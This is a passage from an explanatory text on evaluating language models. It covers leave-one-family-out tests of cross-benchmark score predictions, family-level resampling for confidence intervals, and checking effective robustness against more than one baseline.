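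*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) ran this kind of test on a line that predicts language models' scores on hard science questions from their scores on software tasks. The correlation across 34 models was 0.72, but predictions for a company left out of the fit were off by an average of 9.2 points. By contrast, when Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted full benchmark scores from a small selection of questions in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, leaving out whole families made almost all their methods only slightly worse. They suggested that part of the decline came from the narrower range of scores among the test models.

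Confidence intervals should also account for families. *MIRAGE* does this by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, then drawing members within each, and recalculating the result each time. With this method, a hundred checkpoints from one run would not count as a hundred separate experiments in a plot of classifiers.

Anyone who reports effective robustness should list the baseline models and repeat the calculation with at least one other reasonable baseline, as Ponnock did. If the sign of the effective robustness changes, as it does for the invented model with 85% ID accuracy, reporting a single figure would be misleading.
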